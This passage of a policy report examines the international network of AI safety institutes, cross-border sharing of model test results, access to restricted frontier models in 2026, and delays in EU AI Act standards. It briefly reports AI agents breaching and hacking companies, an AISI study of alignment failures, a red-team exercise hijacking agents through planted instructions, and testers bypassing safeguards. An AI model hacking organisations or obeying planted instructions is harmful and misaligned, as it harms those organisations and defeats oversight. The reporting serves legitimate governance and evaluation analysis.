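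The guide also has no section on reporting, although several of the February points concern reports. It gives no instructions for testing in several languages either, which was one of the eight points of agreement. The Network had more experience of such testing than most evaluators, having run tests in up to ten languages.

The members justify the narrow scope by saying they expect automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. They add that later publications may cover the other kinds of test. They refer readers to NIST and outside researchers for agent tests, and to the research organisation RAND for uplift studies.

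The guide is a published method, so it scores 2. No outside organisation has yet been publicly reported to use it. The members note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. Validity and reproducibility are among the guide's main concerns, so the code might create some demand for it.

### Proposals for a stronger organisation

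Before the launch, several researchers had proposed a firmer structure. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought the Network was a gathering of separate organisations and suggested ways to make it more than that. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended regular meetings and more influence for members that contributed more.

| Proposed in 2024 | What the public record shows |
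|---|---|
| A small secretariat with permanent British and American staff and one to three rotating members | The UK as coordinator for 2026, with no announced secretariat |
| Core, associate and observer members | The ten founding members, with no announced tiers |
| Standing and temporary working groups | Members leading single projects, such as a research agenda that Australia and Canada led |
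| Joint funding, by formula or voluntary | Separate research pledges, with no announced common budget |
| Meetings about every six months | At least five meetings in the first 20 months |

The members have therefore kept meeting but set up little to support the meetings. Adan, Guest and Araujo argued that a secretariat would take work off the institutes that kept joint work going informally. The events of early 2025 support their argument, since the Network depended on a chair whose government kept its experts at home. But the secretariat they proposed might not have helped much, because half of its permanent staff would probably have been American. A secretariat inside an organisation such as the OECD, one of the options in *Safer together*, would have been less exposed to any one government's decisions.

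Money may explain why the UK became the network's coordinator. Its institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, far more than any other member has reported. Canada pledged C$50 million in 2024 but didn't say over how many years. The American government requested an extra $47.7 million for 2025, to cover its institute and wider work on AI research, standards and testing. For most other members, the best figures are estimates that CSIS made in 2024, partly from private conversations with officials. CSIS put budgets at around $10 million a year, and staff at the more established institutes at 20 to 30. It expected the safety unit of the EU AI Office to have about 50. An institute of 25 people with national duties can't easily lend several of them to an international project for a year.

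### Did a narrower remit keep the United States in?

The Network may have survived because its members shifted their focus from safety in general to measurement, which the new American government could support. The order of events is consistent with this. In 2025 the United States kept its technical staff away from Paris and did not take part in the joint test of agents. After the Network turned to measurement, CAISI hosted a meeting, and its draft became the main model for the guide. NIST told an American audience that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts".

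However, the Americans had already attended the Vancouver meeting, when the Network still had its old name, and the members agreed there to carry on. The British institute had also changed its name, so the pressure to rename the Network didn't come only from Washington. No published document shows that the United States threatened to leave.

There is better evidence that the narrow remit made it easier to agree on a text. The members published their list about two months after San Diego and the guide five months after that, whereas in the previous 13 months they had produced tests but no guidance. The quicker agreement could also have had other causes, since the institutes had learned from the joint tests what tends to go wrong, and the American draft gave them a ready-made structure.

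Critics could argue that the Network reached agreement by dropping the questions that mattered most, and the list of exclusions supports them. The change of focus in 2025 can't explain every exclusion, because the Network had already dropped incident monitoring by its launch, under the previous American government. Around the same time, CSIS warned that the law might prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because companies and the leading institutes would probably prefer to keep such arrangements between two parties. The joint work on risk assessment is more likely to have been lost in 2025, since the members had announced it at the launch and it was missing from their 2026 guide.

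National governments have meanwhile continued to work on the harder questions on their own. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, the White House finalised voluntary tests of the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In October, the company Scale released a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the American centre, by then known as CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In November, the centre asked for comments on its own draft on evaluating uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

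If the uplift draft becomes the basis of a Network guide, as AI 800-2 did, the narrow start will look like a sensible first step. For now, other members that want government guidance on uplift have an American draft rather than a joint text. The change of focus probably made it easier to agree on a modest guide, but there is little evidence that it kept the United States in the Network.

### Trust and skill that publications don't show

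The main benefit of such a network may not show up in a list of its publications. *Safer together* argues that joint tests, staff exchanges and workshops let every institute draw on what the others have learned, and that institutes can respond faster to an incident if they already have ways to share data and reach each other. Personal contact could matter a great deal, because a tester who has gone through another team's code and transcripts knows how far to trust that team's next result.

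Some later cooperation fits this argument. After the Network's own tests ended, Singapore and South Korea designed another test of agents together and used it to fix faults they had found earlier. In July 2026 the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum on AI safety (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). After the American institute became CAISI, it wrote a joint paper with the British institute on analysing test logs, a practice the Network's guide recommends. Technical staff evidently kept working together while their governments' policies moved apart.

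The test by Singapore and South Korea is the strongest of these examples because it produced results and built directly on shared experience, whereas a memorandum only records an intention. The British and American institutes had agreed to cooperate before the Network existed, so they might have written their paper without it.

Gains in skill are harder to establish. Kenya's staff went from annotating answers in one joint test to writing tasks for the next, which suggests they had learned something or won more trust. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) didn't list Kenya among the delegations in Vancouver, and no institute has published a comparison of its abilities before and after joining. The clearest sign of trust would be an institute accepting another's result instead of running its own test, but the Network's published documents contain no such case.

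## Who shares test results with whom, and under what rules?

Before one institute can rely on another's test result, it has to see how the other obtained it, which is often impossible for the most advanced models. The Network's joint tests avoided this problem by using mostly open models and public questions. With an unreleased model, the developer usually gives access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. The tester may learn things about the product that a competitor would pay for. The results can also help attackers. For example, a criminal who learns that a model is good at one kind of cyberattack would know which model to try.

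The risk grows with every recipient. If each one has an independent chance p of leaking a document, the chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for two institutes and 18% for ten, the size of the Network. The 2% is illustrative, and real leaks may not be independent, but sharing a secret with another institute never reduces the risk of a leak.

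Testers, like developers, have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of commercial systems needs privacy on both sides, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. In principle, a sealed computer could run the test and release only the score, hiding the questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the tester. Without such systems, institutes need rules about who may see what.

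### Sorting information by risk

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sharing rules for the British and American institutes, which have more direct access to information because leading AI companies operate in their countries. An institute first identifies information that seems worth sharing because it could build consensus, trust or skill. It then asks whether the information might be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

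If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it withholds it from the Network for now but may share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
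| Decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of AI capabilities; detailed test methods; test results for models already on the market |
| Share only with close allies, if at all | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; model weights; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

A single evaluation can fall under all three rules. Suppose an institute tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen. It can give every member the software that ran the test. It has to decide case by case whether to share the detailed method, which may describe how to draw out the dangerous ability. It should share the result with close allies at most until the developer releases the model, and then decide case by case.

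Much of this caution comes from fear of losing the companies' trust. An institute without legal powers can't make a developer hand anything over, and may not know what to ask for. Thurnherr concedes that good relations with companies would matter less if institutes could compel them to share. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, because work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful.

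The sorting treats the Network as a single recipient. This is a practical weakness because the same rules apply to a member with secure computers and vetted staff as to one with neither. The categories are also broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges, so most of the hard decisions fall in the middle row.

### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (8 July 2026) proposes that evaluators "maximize transparency" unless they have a specific reason not to. At a minimum, they should disclose what the test was for, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and any conflicts of interest.

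The exceptions to openness are dangerous datasets, techniques for defeating safeguards and some test questions. An evaluator who can't publish a dataset on chemical weapons can still describe how experts built and checked it, and perhaps add a few harmless invented examples. For ordinary benchmarks, the institute thinks evaluators may have to hold back a large share of the questions, because a developer can generate similar training material from the published ones.

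The Canadian institute distinguishes between audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive a documented method for breaking a model's safeguards, whereas Thurnherr's rules would at most allow sharing such a method case by case.

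The two proposals, neither of which is binding, may differ partly because each side has different things to gain. An institute that often receives other people's results benefits from openness, while one that holds a developer's secrets would suffer most of the harm from a leak. The Canadian paper is more useful to someone writing a report because it describes what to publish in place of the withheld material.

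### Joint American and British tests

The clearest record of governments sharing results on unreleased models comes from the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024. In their agreement of 1 April, they promised a joint test only on a publicly accessible model. But in June, Anthropic announced that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the American institute under the agreement. Thurnherr would keep this kind of sharing among close allies.

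That autumn, both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report in November. Each ran its own tests on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. Both described their tests as separate but complementary. On hacking, for example, the American team used the public benchmark Cybench, while the British team combined public challenges with private ones. The British team found that the model solved 36% of its "apprentice" level challenges, compared with 29% for the best earlier model it tested. Both teams could get past the safeguards with publicly known methods.

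In December 2024, the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, but without a section on safeguards. The model solved 45% of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The difference was four tasks, too few to show reliably that o1 was better at hacking. In both reports, the institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. They published overall scores and outlines of their methods, but not the private questions. They also gave the developers their findings before release.

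Each report is a published finding, which scores 2 on the scale from 0 to 4. Neither contains evidence that a result delayed or changed a release, though a developer may have fixed something without announcing it. Running separate tests took more resources than sharing the work would have, but it let each institute keep its questions private and check whether the other's conclusions seemed plausible.

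The two teams also tested a model already on the market together. In January 2025, the American institute reported an exercise with British red-teamers on hijacking agents through planted instructions. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described work with both institutes and said they had strengthened their protections as a result. These accounts cover each institute's work with a company, so they are weaker evidence of what the institutes told each other.

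### Two partnerships in October 2026

Other pairs of countries have agreed to more sharing than is publicly visible. On 13 October 2026, the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges on AI capabilities, new risks and test methods, but they promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The British and American institutes had used similar wording about staff exchanges two and a half years earlier.

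Under the partnership, the two institutes may share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which belong to the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These channels already have procedures for handling secrets, so the institutes would not have to create their own. But six of the Network's ten members, including France, Japan and the EU, are outside the alliance and would presumably not see these reports.

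The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records a $1 million partnership between the two countries' institutes, signed in July 2025, before the renewal, to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. This is evidence of joint funding, not of shared test results. The renewed agreement scores 1 until something follows from it.

Japan and South Korea have committed to less in writing. Their institutes held a first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to the Japanese news article *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). The Japanese team presented a project in which eight groups are building safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan. The South Korean team described red-teaming with images and sound as well as text. Both teams also discussed how to test models across languages and cultures.

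The institutes wanted the workshop to lay a basis for continuous information sharing, but they announced no signed agreement and no plan for joint work. The workshop scores 0 because no method, dataset or commitment followed. That score covers only the first two months, and the thirty specialists who compared methods may well have learned something. Singapore and South Korea have already shown that two institutes can publish a detailed joint test even though neither country is home to a leading American developer.

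### Who could test the restricted models of 2026

In 2026, access to models became a diplomatic matter. From June, Anthropic gave only approved partners access to Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities. That month, the American government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using models of this class, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths fables and hard truths about AI governance* describes. The cause of the ban is disputed, but some observers blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

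The government lifted the controls on 1 July. AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) shows that the British institute was running Mythos 5 in its cybersecurity evaluations by the end of that month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access by 10 September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months. Both figures can be right if the talks began with the first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April.

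OpenAI gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Anthropic gave the agency access to Mythos, according to an EU spokesman cited in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Both companies are under US jurisdiction, so American policy alone can't explain why Anthropic took longer.

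Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute for testing, although American organisations had access to it. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) calls this the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

| Government body | Model | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
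| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | In use for testing in July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | None before the launch on 1 September |
| ENISA (EU) | GPT-6 Astra | Before 10 September |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 | By 10 September, after months of talks |

A wider restriction soon became public. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the rule applied "because they're American companies" and was standing policy for every new frontier model.

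*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. British testers could presumably still use the public versions, like any customer. But a test after release is too late to affect the launch, and a public version may have safeguards that hide what the model can do.

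On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so the companies could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. The reversal allows developers to give this access but doesn't require it, and it is weaker evidence of cooperation than a published test would be.

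Japan's position is harder to judge. Its institute signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026, as 春夏冬 notes. A memorandum may include access to unreleased models, but neither the institute nor either company has publicly said that Japan tested a restricted model.

### What the American framework lets allies see

The White House's voluntary hacking tests are based on a framework that a June 2026 executive order called for. Officials met the order's deadline, Stanciuc reported, but did not publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

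Outsiders don't know what the framework lets the American government pass on. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. It might let officials share a full report, a summary or nothing. The September request suggests that officials wanted at least to see new models first, and the October reversal suggests that this was a choice rather than a fixed legal rule.

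Observers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the export controls made it a licensing system in practice, because companies had seen what the government could do to a model it disliked. The executive order says that it creates no licensing requirement. For an ally, the arrangement's legal status matters less than developers' incentives. A developer that has had to withdraw a product will probably ask the US government before giving the British government access to a new model, even if no written rule requires this.

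The secrecy also makes it harder for allies to plan. An institute that knows it will get access 30 days after the Americans can hire staff and build tests in advance, which is hard to do under a rule it isn't allowed to read. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access terms as fragmented, with AI companies setting them case by case while governments try to regain some oversight.

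### Trust or location?

Supporters of small groups often argue that a few close allies share more because they trust each other more. The American and British record in 2024 fits this view. The two countries' institutes had compatible skills and an agreement, their governments had a history of intelligence cooperation, and they exchanged results that neither institute shared with the whole Network.

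But the United States and the United Kingdom also had something to exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, the United Kingdom had a large, well-funded institute, and both companies were willing to give it access to their models. The United Kingdom and Canada share secrets through the same alliance, yet their institutes have published no joint test of an unreleased model and are still only exploring coordinated evaluations. This suggests that trust was not the main cause of the joint American and British tests, although Canada's institute is smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

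The events of September 2026 are better evidence, because access changed without any sign of a breakdown in trust between the testers. The British institute had the same partner and much the same staff as before. It lost early access because the government of the developers' home country asked the companies to hold back, and it regained permission when that government changed its mind. The official's explanation cited where the companies came from, not anything the British had done.

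Location doesn't explain everything either. The United Kingdom tested Mythos 5 before ENISA did, although both depended on an American company. The British institute's experience and its record with Anthropic probably helped, and closer security ties with Washington may have helped too. The data-leakage test by Singapore and South Korea suggests that trust and skill can be enough when testers already have access to the models.

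The evidence suggests that the developer and its home government decide whether a foreign institute gets an unreleased model, and that trust then affects which allies they choose and how freely those allies talk to each other afterwards. A small group that has no developer, or lacks a developer's permission, can share methods, software and results on released models, but more trust among its members won't give it early access.

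Legal powers could make access to test results depend less on where a developer is based. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models wherever the developer is based. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement, so even a government that can demand test results would need an agreement before sharing them with an ally.

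## Why were the European standards for the AI Act late?

European lawmakers gave the Commission legal powers that most governments in the Network lack, but they left much of the AI Act's technical detail to standards. A company that sells AI for hiring or policing, for example, must manage risks, keep logs and make its system accurate, and the standards are supposed to describe how. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes them at the Commission's request, which gives it a stronger mandate than the testing institutes' joint bodies. It had a firm deadline of April 2025, but the first standard did not appear until July 2026.

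### From request to legal effect

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the areas it wants the standards to cover. It issued the request for the AI Act, M/593, in May 2023 and replaced it with an amended version, M/613, in 2025. Its *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

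Experts write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups, which they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers who explain the law and point out problems. Once a draft is mature, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment and the national bodies vote. They normally hold a second vote, called the formal vote, before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

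A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether it meets the Act and the Commission's own request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible.

The resulting presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on quality management, an authority that suspects a breach of the quality management duties has to prove it. Without a standard, the company can't know beforehand whether the authority will accept its evidence. The European Parliament and member states can still object after citation, and the Commission may then withdraw or restrict the citation.

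### Promised and actual dates

Sources disagree on the first deadline for the standards. JTC 21's secretariat gave April 2025 in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, while Kroet reported August 2025 in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. April is the better baseline for measuring the delay because the secretariat linked that date to the original request.

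The dates for the two most advanced standards come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* and two CEN-CENELEC catalogue records, *prEN 18286* (2025) and *AI Risk Management* (2026). "prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission issues its request, with standards due in April 2025 |
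| 12 July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without a standard; CEN and CENELEC now expect 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline, August 2026 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry on quality management opens, seven weeks after its planned date |
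| 7 May 2026 | The enquiry on risk management opens, almost 15 months after its planned date |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 30 March 2027 | Forecast publication of the risk management standard |

EN 18286 was more than 14 months late, or 11 months late if counted from August 2025, but it was early against the revised deadline of August 2026. The risk management standard is forecast to be 23 months late.

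### The standards that existed by December 2026

EN 18286 sets out how an organisation that provides AI systems should run its quality management, including who is responsible for what, how it controls a system over its lifetime and which documents it keeps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. It is also the only one with a recorded citation, so it scores 4 on the scale from 0 to 4, higher than any of the institutes' joint tests or guides.

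JTC 21 has published much more than this, but most of it doesn't help a company show compliance. A 2026 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The core of the Commission's request is smaller. The secretariat listed five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, plus others on topics such as datasets and bias.

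In late 2026, 19 months after the first deadline, most of these standards were still drafts, and companies had a cited standard for only one of the ten areas. The German standards body took comments on the risk management text until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The logging part of the trustworthiness standard was available as a draft by July (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

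### How much each cause explains

The standards were late partly because the deadline was short. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards in ten areas, but the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 missed the deadline for EN 18286, but finished it a little over three years after the request, about half the average time.

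The request also came almost 14 months before the final Act was published, which left only nine months until the standards were due. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, JTC 21 began the risk management project in April 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported in September that the committee had approved work on quality management. With starts this late, nobody could realistically have met the April 2025 deadline. But the drafters had the final law from July 2024, and the risk management draft still took 22 months to reach public enquiry.

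The standards were late partly because their subject was new. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points out that the EU asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also mentions limited resources and the need for consensus among very different groups.

The drafters couldn't simply adopt global standards either. ISO and the IEC had published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed from the Act's. The difference seems to concern who is at risk, since the European draft standard on risk management, as DIN describes it, excludes risks to organisations themselves. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the company risks a lawsuit, but the Act is meant to protect the applicants. JTC 21 also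 declined to write its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and the IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context".

Europe has also been late with standards for much older technologies, so the novelty of AI can't be the whole explanation. Smith notes that the revision of the main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

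The size of the committee is another common explanation. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest anyone in the field has seen. The secretariat counted organisations from more than 20 countries. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment on drafts.

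A comparison of two JTC 21 standards suggests that subject matter affected the delay more than the number of members did. The same working group drafts the standards on quality management and risk management. It started on risk management first but finished quality management first, and the risk management standard will probably follow more than eight months later. The number of members may have slowed both projects, but it can't explain the difference between them. Disagreement about which risks are acceptable is a more plausible reason, because a company can document its procedures without settling that question.

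The experts' experience and available time probably mattered more than their number, because newcomers can add to the work before they are able to help with it. In its presentation, the secretariat said that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. It asked national bodies to support them and to send high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some comments fell short.

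JTC 21 doesn't employ these experts, and most rely on an employer or a grant to pay for their time. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, has given over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, or roughly €7,800 each. The funding covers all of information technology, and each expert's share pays for a few weeks of a specialist's work at most. The Commission has also given CEN and CENELEC grants that can pay for secretariat work and outside experts. In early 2026, it had seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act.

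Disputes over working methods came too late to explain the first missed deadline. The best-documented one began in October 2025, six months after that deadline, and concerned measures meant to speed up the work. It may have slowed the work later.

The Commission's own demands also added work. In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They criticised the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. Fixing such basic faults meant substantial rewriting, but without it the drafts would probably have failed the final assessment. The Commission also had a legal reason to be strict, because in the *James Elliott* case of 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The early scrutiny may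 have helped, since the Commission cited EN 18286 only three months after its adoption.

The short deadline and the late start best explain why JTC 21 did not finish the standards by April 2025. The longer delays since then have more to do with the difficulty of the subjects, the drafters' inexperience and the need to satisfy the Commission.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025, it was clear that the standards would not be ready for August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that the two organisations' technical boards responded by assigning six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in JTC 21. The group would finish the drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved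 a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

People leading the drafting of several of the standards wanted the boards to reverse their decision, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reported that committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus and have "serious unintended consequences".

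Their worry is understandable. Suppose a consumer group finds during the enquiry that a draft's test for bias misses discrimination against older applicants. If most national bodies voted yes, the group's comment would be saved for the second version. Meanwhile, companies could use the first version to claim compliance, provided the Commission had cited it.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They added that the enquiry remained open to everyone. This addresses the concern about who may comment, but not how the comments are handled. The Commission offers some protection because it assesses the standards and can refuse to cite a weak one.

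The shortcut has produced little so far. EN 18286 came out more than six months before the date in its earlier catalogue record, but the shortcut may not be the reason. The standard was about to enter public enquiry when the boards met, and CMS described the fast-tracked drafts as covering trustworthiness, datasets and bias. A later record, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also lists a formal approval stage that closed on 11 June 2026, so the national bodies may have voted a second time.

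The other drafts moved more slowly than the boards had hoped. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Participants expected the risk management enquiry to follow soon, but it opened more than five months later. That standard is now forecast for publication in March 2027, so CEN and CENELEC will miss their late-2026 target for at least one core standard.

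### The complaint about transparency

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of CEN and CENELEC. The complaint was about the Commission because the Ombudsman examines maladministration in EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

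The drafters' decisions are partly political. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, she noted that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The risk management draft, for example, requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

Outsiders can't easily find out who makes such choices. CEN and CENELEC keep member lists and minutes on a platform for participants. In a letter, the European Commission (2025) cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing them widely, and suggested that interested people join through their national standards body. Even on the platform, the lists show which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

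In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the interests represented in JTC 21. It cited a 2025 survey by the committee's own group on inclusiveness, in which more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. The survey is weak evidence against the complaint, because its results are on the same closed platform and headcounts don't measure influence.

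Smaller interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But their budgets are modest. The trade union body receives an average of €366,000 a year in EU operating grants and ANEC receives €1.37 million, and these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI.

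The Commission and the European Ombudsman also disagreed about the law. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, since they are part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect. The Ombudsman replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't taken a position on documents from the drafting process.

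The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more transparent procedures, and made several non-binding suggestions. The complaint came after the first deadline, so the dispute over transparency didn't cause the original delay. It does make the October shortcut harder to defend, because outsiders can't see who is in the small drafting group either.

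### When a missed deadline moves the law

On 19 November 2025, a month after the emergency measures, the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of a package described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first of these duties would have applied.

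| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the delayed preparation of standards as a reason for the postponement. A Commission spokesman had pointed out in 2025 that companies didn't strictly need the standards. But the standards committee's delay would have forced many companies to prove compliance in more expensive ways. The postponement spared them this expense, while job applicants and others whom the duties protect have to wait up to 16 months longer.

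The delay had few consequences for JTC 21. When it missed its April 2025 deadline, the Commission set a new one, and when it became clear that most standards would miss that one too, lawmakers postponed the duties. Some companies on the committee will have to follow the rules, and they may gain from a postponement, though they also want the certainty that a standard brings. There is no public evidence that any of them slowed the drafting on purpose.

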